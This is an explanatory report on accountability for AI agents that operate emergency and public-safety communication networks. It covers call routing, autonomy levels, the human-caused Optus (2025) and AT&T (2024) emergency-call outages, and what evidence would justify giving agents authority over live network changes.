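# Accountability for AI agents that run emergency and public-safety communication networks

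## Emergency communication networks and the AI agents that work in them

Emergency communication networks carry calls to numbers such as 911, 112, 999 and 000, and the radio and data traffic of police officers, firefighters and ambulance crews. Most mobile emergency calls travel over commercial networks. Operators, the companies licensed to run those networks, have begun using AI agents in them. An AI agent is software that reads the state of a system, decides on steps towards a goal and carries them out through tools, with or without human approval. Agents in these networks look for faults, save energy and direct traffic. Related software translates and sorts calls in the centres that answer them. Accountability means that someone must explain a failure to a body that can impose consequences. So far, the best-documented outages of emergency calls had human causes, and most operators still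 leave the larger decisions to people.

### From handset to emergency call centre

A mobile emergency call passes through several organisations within seconds. In the United States, the phone first works out its location. Brandon Abley of the National Emergency Number Association told Tech Brew that Apple and Google build an emergency location service into their devices, and that the phone sends its best available position so that the network can choose a destination (*How does 911 call routing work?*, 2024). The call goes by radio to a cell, the area that one of the operator's antennas covers, and then to the core network, the central systems that recognise the emergency number and route the call.

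In the traditional 911 system, the call then reaches a selective router, a switch for 911 traffic that often belongs to another company. The router passes it to an emergency call centre (in US usage, a public safety answering point), where a call taker sends help. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, counts a centre as primary if it receives calls directly from a selective router. The FCC requires mobile operators to pass on every 911 call, whether or not the caller is a customer, and to supply the phone's number and the location of the cell. For years operators chose the centre by the position of the cell tower, so some calls made near a county border went to the wrong county. The FCC (2024) adopted rules for more precise routing.

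Australia handles emergency calls in two stages. Telstra answers calls to 000 and 112 for the whole country, under rules summarised in the Department of Infrastructure's *Emergency call service regulations*. A Telstra call taker asks whether the caller needs police, fire or ambulance, transfers the call, and stays on the line until the emergency service picks up. State and territory services then send the responders. In *How Triple Zero works*, Telstra compares this to a relay, in which a bad handover can slow the response. Someone calling from another operator's phone depends on at least three organisations. None of them can see the call's whole path, and a call taker cannot ring back someone whose call never arrived.

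If a phone cannot reach its own operator, it tries the other networks in range, a process called "camp-on". This can take up to 60 seconds, according to the consumer technology site CyberShack. The phone's automatic location message, which is accurate to about 5 metres outdoors, does not work during camp-on, so the caller has to describe the place aloud. A fault in the core network, as in the 2025 Optus outage, can leave a phone with a good signal, so it never tries another network.

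### First responders' networks

Responders talk to one another mostly over land mobile radio, a dedicated network of masts and rugged handsets that a city, county or state usually runs. A user holds down a button and speaks to a whole group. Many agencies have added push-to-talk apps on commercial mobile networks, where their traffic takes priority over the public's. The best-known of these services is FirstNet, which AT&T runs in the United States under contract to a federal authority. A mobile operator can also reserve part of its network, called a network slice, for one kind of service, such as emergency traffic.

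In April 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology convened 37 first responders and communications engineers, and a main topic was how well the apps can substitute for the radios. According to the *Mission Critical Voice Roundtable Report* (Kahn and Soucy, 2025), most of the radio engineers had inadequate communications between 1% and 25% of the time, and some up to half the time. Participants missed several radio features on broadband devices: a direct mode that links two handsets without a network, higher transmitting power, and an emergency button that works the same way in every app. Police officers in the group relied on broadband most. Others found that radio and priority mobile service complement each other, though some complained that devices make no sound when they change networks, so users cannot tell which network is carrying the call. The group was small and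 invited, and the percentages come from quick polls.

Dedicated radio networks and priority service differ in whether they share equipment with commercial networks, which matters for accountability. A dedicated network can keep working when a commercial network fails. Priority service uses the commercial operator's cells and often its core, so an agent that retunes a commercial cell can affect both the person calling for an ambulance and the crew on its way.

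### How an agent's output becomes a network change

The NGMN Alliance, an association of operators, gives the fullest recent description of agents in mobile networks in *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026). The paper is a design framework with illustrative workflows, not a record of installed systems.

The agent takes in network measurements, alarms, customer tickets, a map of how equipment is connected, and the current settings with their permitted ranges. Engineers give it an intent, a statement of the result they want, such as keeping delay at 15 milliseconds. The agent derives short-lived goals from the intent, and these change with conditions. A language model, often alongside older forms of machine learning, then produces a plan and a request to use a particular tool. None of these steps changes the network. The tool, typically a controller that the operator already owns,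 translates the request into a configuration command for a specific piece of equipment. The NGMN design requires the command to pass checks before it reaches live equipment.

Suppose the goal is to reduce interference between two cells, and the command tilts one antenna down by two degrees. Most users notice nothing or get a better signal. But a stretch of road at the far edge of the cell loses coverage, and a driver who crashes there needs another operator's signal to call for help. This happens even though every step worked as intended and the setting is within its permitted range.

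Several agents may share the work. In NGMN's example of fault repair, a customer's ticket starts a supervising agent, which delegates to an agent for the radio network. The radio agent delegates in turn to a sub-agent, then returns a probable cause with limited confidence. The supervising agent then consults an agent for the core network, resolves any conflict between the two diagnoses, and picks the remedy. Field engineers do any physical repair. If the chosen remedy cuts off emergency calls, the faulty judgement could have arisen in any of these exchanges, and the agents may come from different suppliers.

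Such agents are limited by how fast they can reason. Some radio functions run in loops of 10 milliseconds to one second. NGMN expects proven conventional software to keep handling these, while the agents reason more slowly and use that software as a tool.

### In the network and in the call centre

Network agents repair faults, power down idle equipment and move traffic between cells. Their mistakes can affect thousands of people who do not know an agent was involved. In an emergency call centre, by contrast, the software deals with the conversation itself, and a staff member is usually close enough to hear that something is wrong.

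The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) surveyed how call centres were using AI as of March 2025 and described it as a decision-support tool that centres were adopting gradually. In Jefferson County, Colorado, an AI assistant was processing up to 40% of calls on administrative lines. Charleston County, South Carolina, had an AI call taker called Matthew for its administrative lines and an online portal. In Orleans Parish, Louisiana, live translation and transcription let staff process calls 70% faster because they no longer needed an outside interpreter. Nashville had been transcribing calls in real time since June 2024.

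Only some of this is the work of an agent. A transcription tool produces text for a person to read, while an assistant that takes a call, collects a report and closes it has acted. Suppliers now openly sell the second kind. Motorola Solutions offers a "Non-Emergency Call Agent" that handles designated calls by voice, text, email or chatbot, and promises that people remain the decision-makers. The risk lies in how calls are designated. People do ring administrative lines with emergencies, and a caller who plays down chest pain may sound routine, so deciding that a call is not urgent is itself a safety decision. Calls are also sorted within the emergency queue, where software helps staff decide which call to listen to, according to a police 911 director quoted by Motorola Solutions.

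### Autonomy levels and the human's place

TM Forum, an industry association, grades network autonomy from level 0 to level 5 by who does each of five tasks: carrying out actions, noticing what is happening, analysing why, deciding what to do, and setting the intent. The table follows the division of tasks in a standard from 3GPP, the body that writes mobile specifications. That division appears in iTecSpec's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels*. The table uses the level names listed by the software supplier BMC.

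| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 Manual | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1 Assisted | Shared | Shared | People | People | People |
| 2 Partial | System | Shared | Shared | People | People |
| 3 Conditional | System | System | Shared | Shared | People |
| 4 High | System | System | System | System | Shared |
| 5 Full | System | System | System | System | System |

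A level in TM Forum's scheme applies to one job in one part of a network. Telecoms Tech News (2026) points to a row in the scheme that press releases tend to leave out, which shows that level 4 covers "select scenarios" and only level 5 covers all scenarios. An operator with two validated level 4 jobs may still be at level 2 or 3 overall.

Three phrases describe a person's role in a single action. With a human in the loop, a person must approve the action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody is watching or nobody could react in time. The levels correspond only loosely to these roles. At level 2, people make the decisions, so they are in the loop almost by definition, yet nobody approves each cycle of a control loop that runs every 10 milliseconds. At level 4, people normally stay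 on the loop, but NGMN's level 4 design for fault repair still allows for human approval of high-risk steps. An investigator who knows only that a network was at level 4 therefore cannot tell whether anyone approved a particular change.

### Deployment in late 2026

In August 2026 the NGMN Alliance put most operators at level 2 or 3 of network autonomy, with level 4 as the next target. Other estimates vary. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* reports a TM Forum survey of 125 people at 80 companies, in which 21% placed their company at level 3 or above, and an Accenture study that put 79% of operators at level 0 or 1. Measurement is part of the problem. TM Forum has found its own evaluation tool too subjective, and in its *Telco industry further standardizes autonomous network assessment*, Qian Bing of China Telecom predicts that without outside review,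 every operator would have graded itself at level 4 by 2025.

Some level 4 claims have now passed outside review. In 2025 TM Forum validated two jobs at Thailand's True Corporation, according to TelecomTV's *Thai telco True boasts level 4 automation*. One is an energy-saving system that powers down base stations when nobody is using them and turns them back on when demand returns. Emergency callers depend on those base stations too. In June 2026 NBN Co, which runs Australia's national broadband network, gained a validation for an agent that counters weather-related interference on its fixed wireless service. According to its supplier, Ericsson (2026), the agent finds the cause, applies a remedy and reverses it if necessary, without human intervention "in the standard operational flow". That wording leaves open how often conditions are not standard, and who is on duty then. Malaysia's DNB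 followed with a validation for radio fault management (TeleSemana, *DNB y Ericsson obtienen de TM Forum una validación de nivel 4*, 2026).

The totals are less certain. TelecomTV counted 48 certificates by November 2025, but Telecoms Tech News counted only 40 validations in June 2026, perhaps because some certificates record levels below 4. *TM Forum otorga más de 35 validaciones de redes autónomas* (TeleSemana, 2026) reports more than 35 further validations in November 2026.

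Network automation has already operated during at least one disaster. T-Mobile's technology chief, John Saw, said that the company's autonomous network made about 30,000 antenna adjustments during Winter Storm Fern in January 2026 to keep customers connected. This is the operator's own account, and it doesn't include results for emergency calls.

Deutsche Telekom, a large operator, has expanded its use of AI while limiting the AI's authority. De Looper (2026) reports in *Deutsche Telekom scales OpenAI across its network* that the company's partnership with OpenAI had moved from pilot to production by July, including in network automation. In October the company was aiming for increasingly autonomous networks while keeping human approval for critical changes, according to Tomás (2026) in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation*. This caution seems to be widespread.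 The research firm TeckNexus followed 50 operators and found none that had removed human reviewers from exception handling, according to Telecoms Tech News.

Agents built specifically for disaster response exist as research designs. *Integration of Agentic AI with 6G Networks for Mission-Critical Applications* (Khowaja, Dev and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system whose agents assess a disaster, allocate resources and send recommendations to responders, who can accept, change or override them. A scaled-down version cut initial response time by an average of 5.6 minutes in tests using historical disaster records and a simulated 5G network, where no crew had to act on its recommendations.

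### One lost call

On 1 March 2024, Telstra's emergency call takers struggled for 90 minutes to transfer calls. The Australian communications regulator, ACMA (2024), found that Telstra failed 127 times to transfer a caller who wanted an emergency service. Problems with conventional systems and out-of-date procedures caused the failures, and no AI agent was involved. Any one of those calls can illustrate the differences between four words that people often use interchangeably.

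Responsibility is a task or duty that someone holds before anything goes wrong. Telstra, for example, already had a duty to transfer the call when the caller dialled. That duty comes from the *Telecommunications (Emergency Call Service) Determination 2019*, a legal instrument that also requires operators to carry emergency calls to the emergency services.

Accountability begins after a call is lost. Following its Triple Zero outage, Telstra had to answer to the regulator, ACMA, which could make findings against it. Telstra's chief executive also published an explanation, *Our Triple Zero outage*, which listed changes and apologized to everyone who had tried to call, but the public didn't have ACMA's power to act on what it was told.

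Liability is a legal obligation to pay compensation or a penalty. Telstra paid a fine of more than A$3 million for breaching the emergency-call rules. The consumer body ACCAN puts the number of breaches at 473, including the 127 failed transfers. A person whose call failed would need to make a separate claim for compensation.

Trust is a willingness to rely on someone or something without checking each act. The caller trusted 000 to work, and engineers who let an agent retune cells overnight trust the agent. NGMN expects operators to adopt level 4 only when they can trust the AI as much as a skilled human. But trust can be misplaced. In *Autonomous networks are one thing*, Pearce (2026) asks how much autonomy an operator can safely grant an agent if the operator cannot prove what the agent did or that it stayed within its limits.

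If an agent's change had lost the call, the agent could not have answered to ACMA or paid a fine, even if it had been given the task and engineers had trusted it. NGMN, an industry body, holds that operators remain "accountable for all actions initiated by agents", but its position has no legal force. It also doesn't settle what the operator may recover from the supplier that sold the agent, or what the operator may fairly expect of the engineer on duty that night.

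## How blame was assigned in earlier emergency-call outages

Shortly after midnight on 18 September 2025, Nokia engineers locked a gateway in the network of Optus, Australia's second-largest operator, to prepare for a firewall upgrade. Optus had asked for the lock, and three Nokia reviewers had approved the procedure. Most emergency calls that depended on the gateway then failed for almost 14 hours. In February 2024, two AT&T employees put misconfigured equipment into service, and within three minutes AT&T's mobile customers across the United States lost voice service. People, not AI agents, planned and made both changes. So many of them contributed that it was hard to say who should answer for the result.

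### Optus, 18 September 2025

Optus's board commissioned a review from Kerry Schott, a former director of NBN Co, and released it in December 2025. According to a summary in the trade newsletter CommsDay, republished by TelSoc, Australia's Telecommunications Association, Schott counted at least ten mistakes, some made by Optus and others by Nokia, the supplier that handled much of Optus's network operations.

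The firewall, which filters network traffic, was the sixteenth of eighteen due for an upgrade. The first fifteen upgrades had gone well, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus*, a resilience engineer's critique of the review. Engineers can normally upgrade this type of firewall without isolating any equipment, and they had done so six times in the same programme, most recently on 4 September.

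This time an Optus engineer assumed that isolation was necessary, checked with a colleague, and approved the plan on 15 September "to err on the side of caution". But isolating a gateway is safe only if its traffic has somewhere else to go. In its request to Nokia's operations centre in Chennai, India, Optus asked for a lock but did not clearly ask for calls to be diverted first. Some of the network engineers who might have objected had missed the planning meetings, and others had doubts but did not escalate them.

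On 17 September, Nokia chose a written procedure from 2022 that did not automatically include the diversion. A newer procedure existed, and engineers had used it at the same exchange a few weeks before. Three reviewers missed the gap. Nokia checked that Optus wanted the gateway locked. It also gave notice that work would start that night, but got no reply. Nokia rated the change as both urgent and "no impact", a combination Schott found unjustified. This rating let the change skip a deeper engineering review. The senior Change Advisory Board never looked at the change because the asset inventory listed the firewall as low risk. The plan split the work over two nights, for reasons Schott could not establish, while a single session would have kept the gateway locked for about six hours.

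When the gateway locked, ordinary calls failed briefly, then registered again through secondary gateways. Emergency calls did not recover because a phone has to make a new registration attempt for each one. Without the main gateway, the phone had to select another gateway, operator or radio technology. Of 605 attempted emergency calls, 84 connected by another path within Optus and 66 connected through Telstra or TPG. The other 455, about 75%, apparently never connected. Some accounts count all the attempts as failures, including *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, which Chisholm gave for the communications department.

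An earlier safety fix may have contributed to the failed calls. A timer sets how long a phone keeps trying an emergency call before it looks for an alternative. Optus had cut it from 600 seconds to 10 after the regulator raised concerns about a Google phone that could not reach 000 again after a failed call. Other Australian operators use 150 to 600 seconds. TelSoc's account describes the short timer as the most significant technical difference between Optus and the other operators, and Optus has since gone back to 600. The timer's role is still unsettled, because some phones of the same model got through that day and others didn't. Many phones also lost time searching for 3G networks that no longer existed.

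### Thirteen hours of warnings

The first alert came within minutes, but Nokia's staff attributed it to the planned work. A second alert about half an hour later led Optus to open an incident and ask whether the firewall was the cause, but nobody investigated further. Checks after the change showed call failures rising when they should have been falling, but the engineers doing the checks missed this. Optus monitored only the national total of emergency calls, which made a failure confined to a few states hard to see. The missing calls never reached Telstra's 000 answering service, which also noticed nothing unusual, as iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports.

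Between 10:13 am and 2:11 pm, five customers contacted Optus to say that they could not get through to 000, and all five described the fault correctly. Customer service staff followed a script that focused on whether the caller was in immediate danger, so nobody passed the reports on. Optus tested emergency calls only after South Australia's ambulance service raised the alarm at 1:31 pm. It declared a major incident at 1:51 pm and told Nokia to unlock the gateway at 2:20 pm, and service returned within minutes.

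At 2:52 pm, according to Chisholm, Optus told the communications department that the fault had affected up to ten calls. It still did not know how many people's emergency calls had failed. Finding the callers' phone numbers took around 12 hours because the calls had not reached the core emergency systems, and staff then made welfare checks manually. Optus's chief executive told senators at a hearing that the company had since cut the search to about 90 minutes (TelSoc, 2026).

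The count of deaths has also changed. Early reports linked four deaths to the outage, and Chisholm's statement gave three. In December 2025, Optus said police now linked only two to the outage, according to Information Age. Two is the better figure, though it rests on Optus's account of what the police said. Coroners were still investigating in September 2026, according to The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends*.

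### Who answered for the Optus outage

Within days, Optus chief executive Stephen Rue attributed the outage to a "deviation from established processes", because nobody had diverted the calls before locking the equipment, iTnews reported in *Optus says traffic not diverted away from firewall before upgrade*. His explanation was accurate but incomplete. It placed the fault with whoever did the work that night, even though Optus's request had left out the diversion.

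Schott also found failures much higher in the company. Optus had adopted the standard "three lines of defence" for managing risk, in which teams control the risks in their own work, a separate risk department checks them, and internal auditors check both. Schott considered this system barely developed. The risk department lacked staff and authority, and the auditors had already identified many of the problems but lacked the standing to get anyone to act on their recommendations. One crisis manual ran to more than 40 pages, which Schott thought nobody would read in a crisis. These were management failures, and some managers had received written warnings about them.

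However, on 30 September 2025, eleven weeks before it released Schott's review, the board had already said it was confident that Rue and the executive team would carry out the necessary reforms (Optus, 2025). In November the chairman, John Arthur, told a Senate inquiry that there would be accountability, "and not just for junior people", once the investigations had finished. The University of Sydney (2025) asked how much the public would ever learn about payouts to departing executives. When the review came out, Arthur promised consequences ranging from financial penalties to dismissal but did not name a person or a team.

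No one is publicly known to have been dismissed over the outage. The finance chief and the information chief both left, but Optus did not link either departure to the outage (SBS News, *Optus executives step down as triple-zero disaster fallout continues*). Rue stayed and, in February 2026, conceded that a "culture of carelessness" had existed (Crivellaro and Ikonomou, 2026, *Optus boss grilled over fatal outage as telco eyes cuts*). In May, Optus (2026) accepted "full accountability" in a results announcement that listed technical fixes, named no individuals and reported a 23% rise in operating profit.

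| Who | What went wrong | Public blame | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optus engineers | Missed meetings; asked for a lock without a clear diversion; did not pursue an alert | Schott found a "lack of care"; Rue cited departure from process | Board promised penalties up to dismissal but gave no names |
| Nokia engineers | Chose an old procedure; missed the gap in three reviews; misjudged the risk; dismissed an alert | Schott criticised them alongside Optus's engineers | Optus sped up an existing plan to bring the work back to Australia |
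| Customer service staff | Did not pass on five accurate reports | Optus told senators that staff had failed to escalate | Optus is moving about 300 customer service roles to Australia |
| Executives and board | Weak risk management; little action on audit findings; national-only monitoring | Senators and the union held them responsible | Rue kept the post; two executives left, with no stated link |
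| Optus as a company | Failed to carry the calls | Schott, senators and ACMA | ACMA took it to court |

ACMA brought that case in July, alleging 1,005 breaches of two duties (ACMA, 2026). Two months later the Senate committee published its report, and the committee's chair, Sarah Hanson-Young, also blamed the regulator, calling ACMA "more of a lap dog than a watchdog". The committee wanted the government to consider taking the national 000 answering service away from Telstra, although Telstra had not caused this outage.

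### AT&T, 22 February 2024

AT&T's outage was larger and shorter, and the FCC, a public body, investigated it. According to the FCC's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024), an employee added a new network element to expand capacity during routine maintenance at 2:42 am Central time. A colleague had configured the element incorrectly, and no other engineer had reviewed the work first, although AT&T's own rules required it.

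The next piece of equipment lacked a control that would have contained the error, so it passed the bad traffic further into the network. At 2:45 am the core network automatically entered "protect mode", which disconnected every device and was meant to stop the fault from spreading. More than 125 million registered devices lost service. The outage blocked over 92 million voice calls, including more than 25,000 to emergency call centres. A phone in SOS mode, which allows emergency calls without a normal connection, could reach 911 through another operator's tower but not through AT&T's.

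Engineers took close to two hours to find and remove the faulty element. Removing it did not reconnect the phones, because each one had to register again before it could make calls, and all of them tried at once. AT&T had installed a mechanism that could disconnect phones nationwide, but it had not prepared for them all to reconnect. The registration systems were overloaded, so phones failed to register and tried again. Staff rebooted some systems and closed off access to congested ones. Registrations returned to normal at 12:30 pm, nearly ten hours after the outage began, and some 911 calls kept failing through the afternoon.

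First responders lost service along with everyone else. AT&T prioritized FirstNet over its commercial customers and restored FirstNet's infrastructure by 5:00 am, but it first notified FirstNet agencies at 5:53 am, over three hours after the failure. Until then, a police officer whose phone went dead at 3 am had not heard from AT&T whether the problem was the phone, the local tower or the whole network, or whether to switch to radio.

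The FCC called one employee's misconfiguration the direct cause, but attributed every contributing factor to AT&T as a company. Laboratory tests had not revealed the problem, checks after installation were inadequate, and nothing prevented staff from loading an unapproved change. Within 48 hours, AT&T searched its network for other equipment that lacked the same control and fixed what it found. It later changed its procedures so that maintenance cannot start until someone confirms the peer review.

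| Who | What went wrong | Public blame | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who configured the element | Entered the wrong configuration | FCC called this the direct cause, without naming the person | None made public |
| Employee who loaded it | Put an unreviewed change into the live network | FCC identified this as the second step | None made public |
| AT&T Mobility | Weak testing and approval controls; too little capacity for phones to reconnect | FCC attributed all the factors to the company | Referral to the FCC's enforcement staff; no penalty made public |

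AT&T paid the FCC $950,000 in an August 2024 settlement, but that was for an earlier 911 outage, on 22 August 2023. RCR Wireless News' *FCC settles network outage issues with AT&T, Altice* notes that the settlement did not cover the nationwide failure, which had brought no penalty by then. No penalty has become public since. AT&T gave affected customers a $5 credit, according to Digital Trends.

The lack of a fine is less surprising given what the FCC could enforce. It referred the case for possible breaches of its rules on outage reporting and 911 service. Peer review, laboratory trials and a written plan for reversing a change are industry best practices that the FCC only recommends. It concluded in a public notice of November 2024 that following them would probably have prevented or reduced the outage, and noted that all of them had existed for almost a decade or longer. It encouraged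 operators to adopt them "where appropriate".

### Penalise individuals, or ask why they did it?

The Optus board never published a full argument for punishing staff, but from what Arthur said, its case was that Optus had controls and people didn't follow them. According to TelSoc, Arthur told senators in February 2026 of being "shocked" by the extent of this. Schott had already concluded that only "a lack of care about a critical service" and a lack of discipline could explain the mistakes. If that is right, a company that accepts full accountability while nobody in it loses anything gives its staff little reason to take more care next time.

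Surfing Complexity rejects the diagnosis. The post comes from resilience engineering, the study of how people keep complicated systems working. Practitioners favour "blameless" reviews, which assume that people usually did what seemed sensible with the information they had, and try to find out why it seemed sensible. By that standard, Schott's list of ten mistakes is only a starting point. A blameless review would also examine why someone thought it was right to classify the upgrade as having no impact, and why three reviewers overlooked the same missing step. The document may have been hard to read, or reviewers may normally have had only a few minutes for it. Schott reported that Nokia had picked the 2022 procedure "for reasons that are unclear", but did not pursue the question further.

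The most telling example is the engineer who carried out the work. Schott counted using the wrong procedure as a mistake in its own right, but this engineer correctly followed a procedure that colleagues had selected and reviewed, so dismissing them for indiscipline would be perverse. The post also draws on the late safety researcher Richard Cook, who argued that organisations leave the balance between speed, cost and risk vague, so frontline workers have to settle it by what they do, and others call the choice an error if things go badly. Optus's engineer isolated the firewall to be careful, and the ten-second timer was also meant to help emergency callers.

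The critique overstates its case in claiming that none of the ten mistakes involved a failure to follow process. Engineers missed meetings where they were supposed to assess the change, and the change was misclassified, so it skipped a review it should have had. The critic also admits not knowing what access Schott had to the people involved. But the practical objection still holds, because Optus now has a list of things to forbid and little knowledge of why competent people did them.

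After the AT&T report, an expert named Ellis made a similar complaint to SC World, saying that the FCC repeatedly blamed "an AT&T Mobility employee" for a type of failure that network engineers everywhere would recognise. Safe automatic deployment of network hardware is difficult to build, so a person often triggers the fault. The criticism is somewhat unfair to the FCC, because most of its findings concerned the company's missing controls.

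The Communication Workers Union took a different position on Optus, objecting only to who would be blamed. Its assistant national secretary, James Perkins, told Information Age that Schott had not recommended job losses and that those at the top should answer instead. Paul Brereton, head of Australia's anti-corruption commission, had doubts even about blaming those at the top. The New Daily (2023) reported that when Optus's previous chief executive resigned after the 2023 outage, Brereton called it "a sacrifice to the gods" that would do nothing for the company's operations. The events of 2025 lend him some support, since Optus's emergency calls failed again after it had changed its chief executive.

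Cutting executives' pay is a middle course between dismissing them and issuing a statement of regret. After Telstra's outage of 8 July 2026, its board cut the chief executive's pay by A$607,000 and reduced the bonuses of the other senior executives, Shepparton News reports. One of them, the former head of networks, lost 20% of a short-term bonus despite having left a few weeks before the outage. The board penalized executives for the positions they held, without needing to find that anyone had been careless. The penalties were also mild, since the chief executive's total pay still rose 11%, to A$6.8 million.

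Individual penalties make the most sense for people who had the time, information and authority to fix a known weakness. At Optus, that means whoever received the audit findings and did not act on them, rather than an engineer working in Chennai at midnight with an approved procedure. Schott noted that morale in the offshore operation appeared poor, which might discourage staff from challenging errors. The threat of dismissal is unlikely to make them more willing to speak up.

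### What an AI agent could have changed

No AI agent worked on either network change, so how one might have helped has to be inferred from what people did. Software could most easily have caught the mismatches between documents. An agent with access to Optus's change records could have pointed out that six earlier upgrades had involved no lock, found the newer procedure, and questioned why the change was described as both urgent and harmless. Some of these checks don't need AI. A simple rule can reject an outdated procedure, and AT&T has added a similar rule that requires confirmed peer review.

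An agent might have been more useful later in the night, when the evidence was scattered. Nokia had dismissed one alert, Optus had opened an incident about another, the call failure rate was rising, and by mid-morning customers were describing the fault to staff in a different department. Nobody saw all of this evidence together. An agent could have combined it if both companies had given it access to their records, but it would still have needed regional figures, because the fault didn't show in the national total. Optus has since adopted a more direct remedy, making about 2,000 test calls a day to 000 across small regions.

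Even if an AI agent had detected the problem at Optus, that might not have been enough. Engineers had doubts about the plan before the work began, and the alerts did fire. An agent's warning would have gone to the same busy people, who could have explained it away too, unless the agent also had the power to put the change on hold.

An agent could easily have repeated some of the other mistakes. Given the same request and approved procedure, it would probably have locked the gateway, since nothing in its instructions forbade it. Replacing the three reviewers with three agents would add little protection if all three ran on the same model and overlooked the same things. An agent that discounted alarms during planned maintenance would have made Nokia's mistake with the first alert. An AI assistant on the customer service line, following the same script, could have given the same useless answer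 to all five callers and to any others who rang.

A faster rollback would have had very different effects in the two outages. Optus's service came back within minutes of the unlocking, so an agent with permission to reverse the change as soon as failures rose might have ended the outage in its first hour. At AT&T, automation had already acted faster than any person could intervene. Removing the faulty element sooner would have shortened the total blackout, but millions of phones would still have tried to register at the same time. BTW Media argues that a rollback is incomplete if the repaired network cannot reconnect its users.

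Working faster would also have spread the original error. Optus was upgrading its firewalls one at a time and had three left to do when emergency calls failed. An agent that upgraded all three in one night, using the 2022 procedure, could have locked more gateways before the first customer complained. Some of the 84 callers who got through by another route on Optus's network might then have found that route blocked too.

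## What evidence would justify trusting an agent with a live network

Optus and Nokia engineers had completed fifteen firewall upgrades without trouble before the sixteenth cut off emergency calls. An AI agent's good record may likewise be a poor guide for an operator deciding whether to let it make the next change to a live network.

Trust rests on a belief about how an agent will behave, which evidence can support or undermine. *Trust for AN*, from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, lists questions an operator might have about an autonomous network, including how much people can trust it and what level of trust is enough. The answers depend on what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that misreads an alarm in a report to an engineer wastes some of the engineer's time, but if it locks a gateway because of the same misreading, callers may be unable to reach the emergency number 000.

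### Reading a network and changing it

In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) asked whether evidence of safety grows in step with the authority given to language-model agents in network and IT operations. They searched 16 groups of sources, from research databases to standards bodies, mainly for work published between January 2020 and August 2026. They found 4,886 records and kept 185 after removing duplicates and irrelevant work and updating the collection.

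Only 28 of the 185 sources tested a language model on a network or IT operations task. The rest covered topics such as conventional network checkers, agents in other fields and official standards. Of the 28, 13 evaluated a working system, and the table sorts these by how much the system could do.

| What the system may do | Number of systems | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Find and summarise information | 1 | Real operations |
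| Investigate faults without changing anything | 7 | Five from real operations, one from a controlled setting, one from an early live prototype |
| Propose changes or carry out limited ones | 5 | One from real operations, four from controlled settings |
| Run a continuous loop of changes by itself | 0 | None |

Six of the eight systems that only read had evidence from real operations, compared with one of the five that could propose or make changes. No study followed a change from proposal through an independent check and execution to its reversal. An operator would most want to see evidence of that full process before giving an agent control of equipment that carries emergency calls.

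The studies also differ greatly in size. To test diagnosis, Ahmed and colleagues compared a model's suggested causes or fixes with the records of more than 40,000 incidents, and another team used 100,000. To test action, Cao and colleagues gave a GPT-4-based agent 150 Linux administration tasks in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no harm. The telecoms examples are also modest. One is an early prototype that monitored the network at OFC, an optical communications conference, and another is TeleEval-OS, a benchmark whose 13 tasks include opening, resolving and closing fault tickets. Neither shows whether an agent can retune a cell without losing an emergency call.

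Earlier models struggled even to diagnose failures. On ITBench, a set of 94 IT automation scenarios, agents initially succeeded in 13.8% of tasks that involved keeping services running and 25.2% of security compliance tasks. OpenRCA supplied more than 68 gigabytes of logs and measurements from 335 failures, and the best agent fully diagnosed only a small fraction of them. The OpenRCA results came from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long since overtaken, so they are a poor guide to what an agent can diagnose in late 2026. OpenRCA also tests only diagnosis, so even a perfect score would not show whether an agent can repair failures, which is the main gap in the evidence.

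The survey had no preregistered method, and its records were not each screened by two people independently. According to the survey, companies also run some agents without publishing results, so operators, perhaps including those with validated level 4 jobs, may hold better evidence in private. The survey compares only 13 systems, too few to establish how common any safeguard is. It does show that outsiders would find very little published proof that an agent can safely change a live network.

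### Earning authority in steps

Bilal and colleagues rank tests by how closely they resemble real work. Written questions test a model's knowledge. A replay of a past incident shows which queries the agent makes and whether it stops when the evidence runs out. In a sandbox, the agent can change a simulated network. A live testbed adds running equipment and deliberate faults. The most demanding test is a canary trial, in which the agent changes a small part of a system first and a drop in service triggers a rollback.

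The NGMN Alliance proposes a similar progression for the agent's authority. An operator would first run a level 4 system under supervision, effectively at level 3, or as a canary, and reduce supervision as it gained confidence in the system. Supervised running produces useful evidence, but the results reflect the work of both the agent and its supervisors. If engineers stop one dangerous change in every thousand, the network's record shows no failures from those changes, although the agent alone would have caused one. The operator has to count the changes that people stopped as well as those that went wrong.

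NGMN's design also gives each agent a reputation score, based on a record of what the agent undertook to do and feedback on whether it did so. Recent feedback can count for more. Agents with higher scores get more work and wider access. NGMN suggests measuring the accuracy of an agent's decisions, the share of its changes that succeed and its rate of false alarms.

Such a score could be badly misleading about emergencies. NGMN leaves the formula open, so suppose an agent makes 100 routine changes a day, all successful, and the weight of each result halves every 30 days. During a storm, one of its changes cuts off emergency calls in a town. The agent's score falls from 100% to about 99.98%. After 360 days, when the next storm season may be starting, the failure has 1/4,096 of its original weight. Giving older results less weight makes sense because success on last year's network proves less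 about this year's, but it also nearly erases the few results that matter most.

NGMN allows for scores with several dimensions, so an operator could keep a separate score for each kind of action and each set of conditions. The operator could also let successes expire but keep serious failures on the record. An agent with 50,000 successful energy-saving changes would have no score for rerouting emergency calls in a flood, so engineers would know they had no evidence that it could do that.

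Scores also depend on someone noticing the failures, and a caller whose call never connects sends no feedback. At Optus, where people rather than an AI agent made the mistakes, the gateway change would have scored as a success for most of the day if the score had been based on the national total of emergency calls.

It can also be hard to tell which agent a record belongs to. NGMN wants every agent to keep a stable identity so that its history stays attached to it. Johann Reindl and Guenter Klas, who led the NGMN project, say in Fierce Network's *NGMN* that this is unnecessary for a trial of a single agent but essential when several agents work together on a live network. They did not know how widely operators had adopted agent identities. A stable identity can also mislead, because an agent that receives a new model under its old name keeps a reputation based on the old model's performance.

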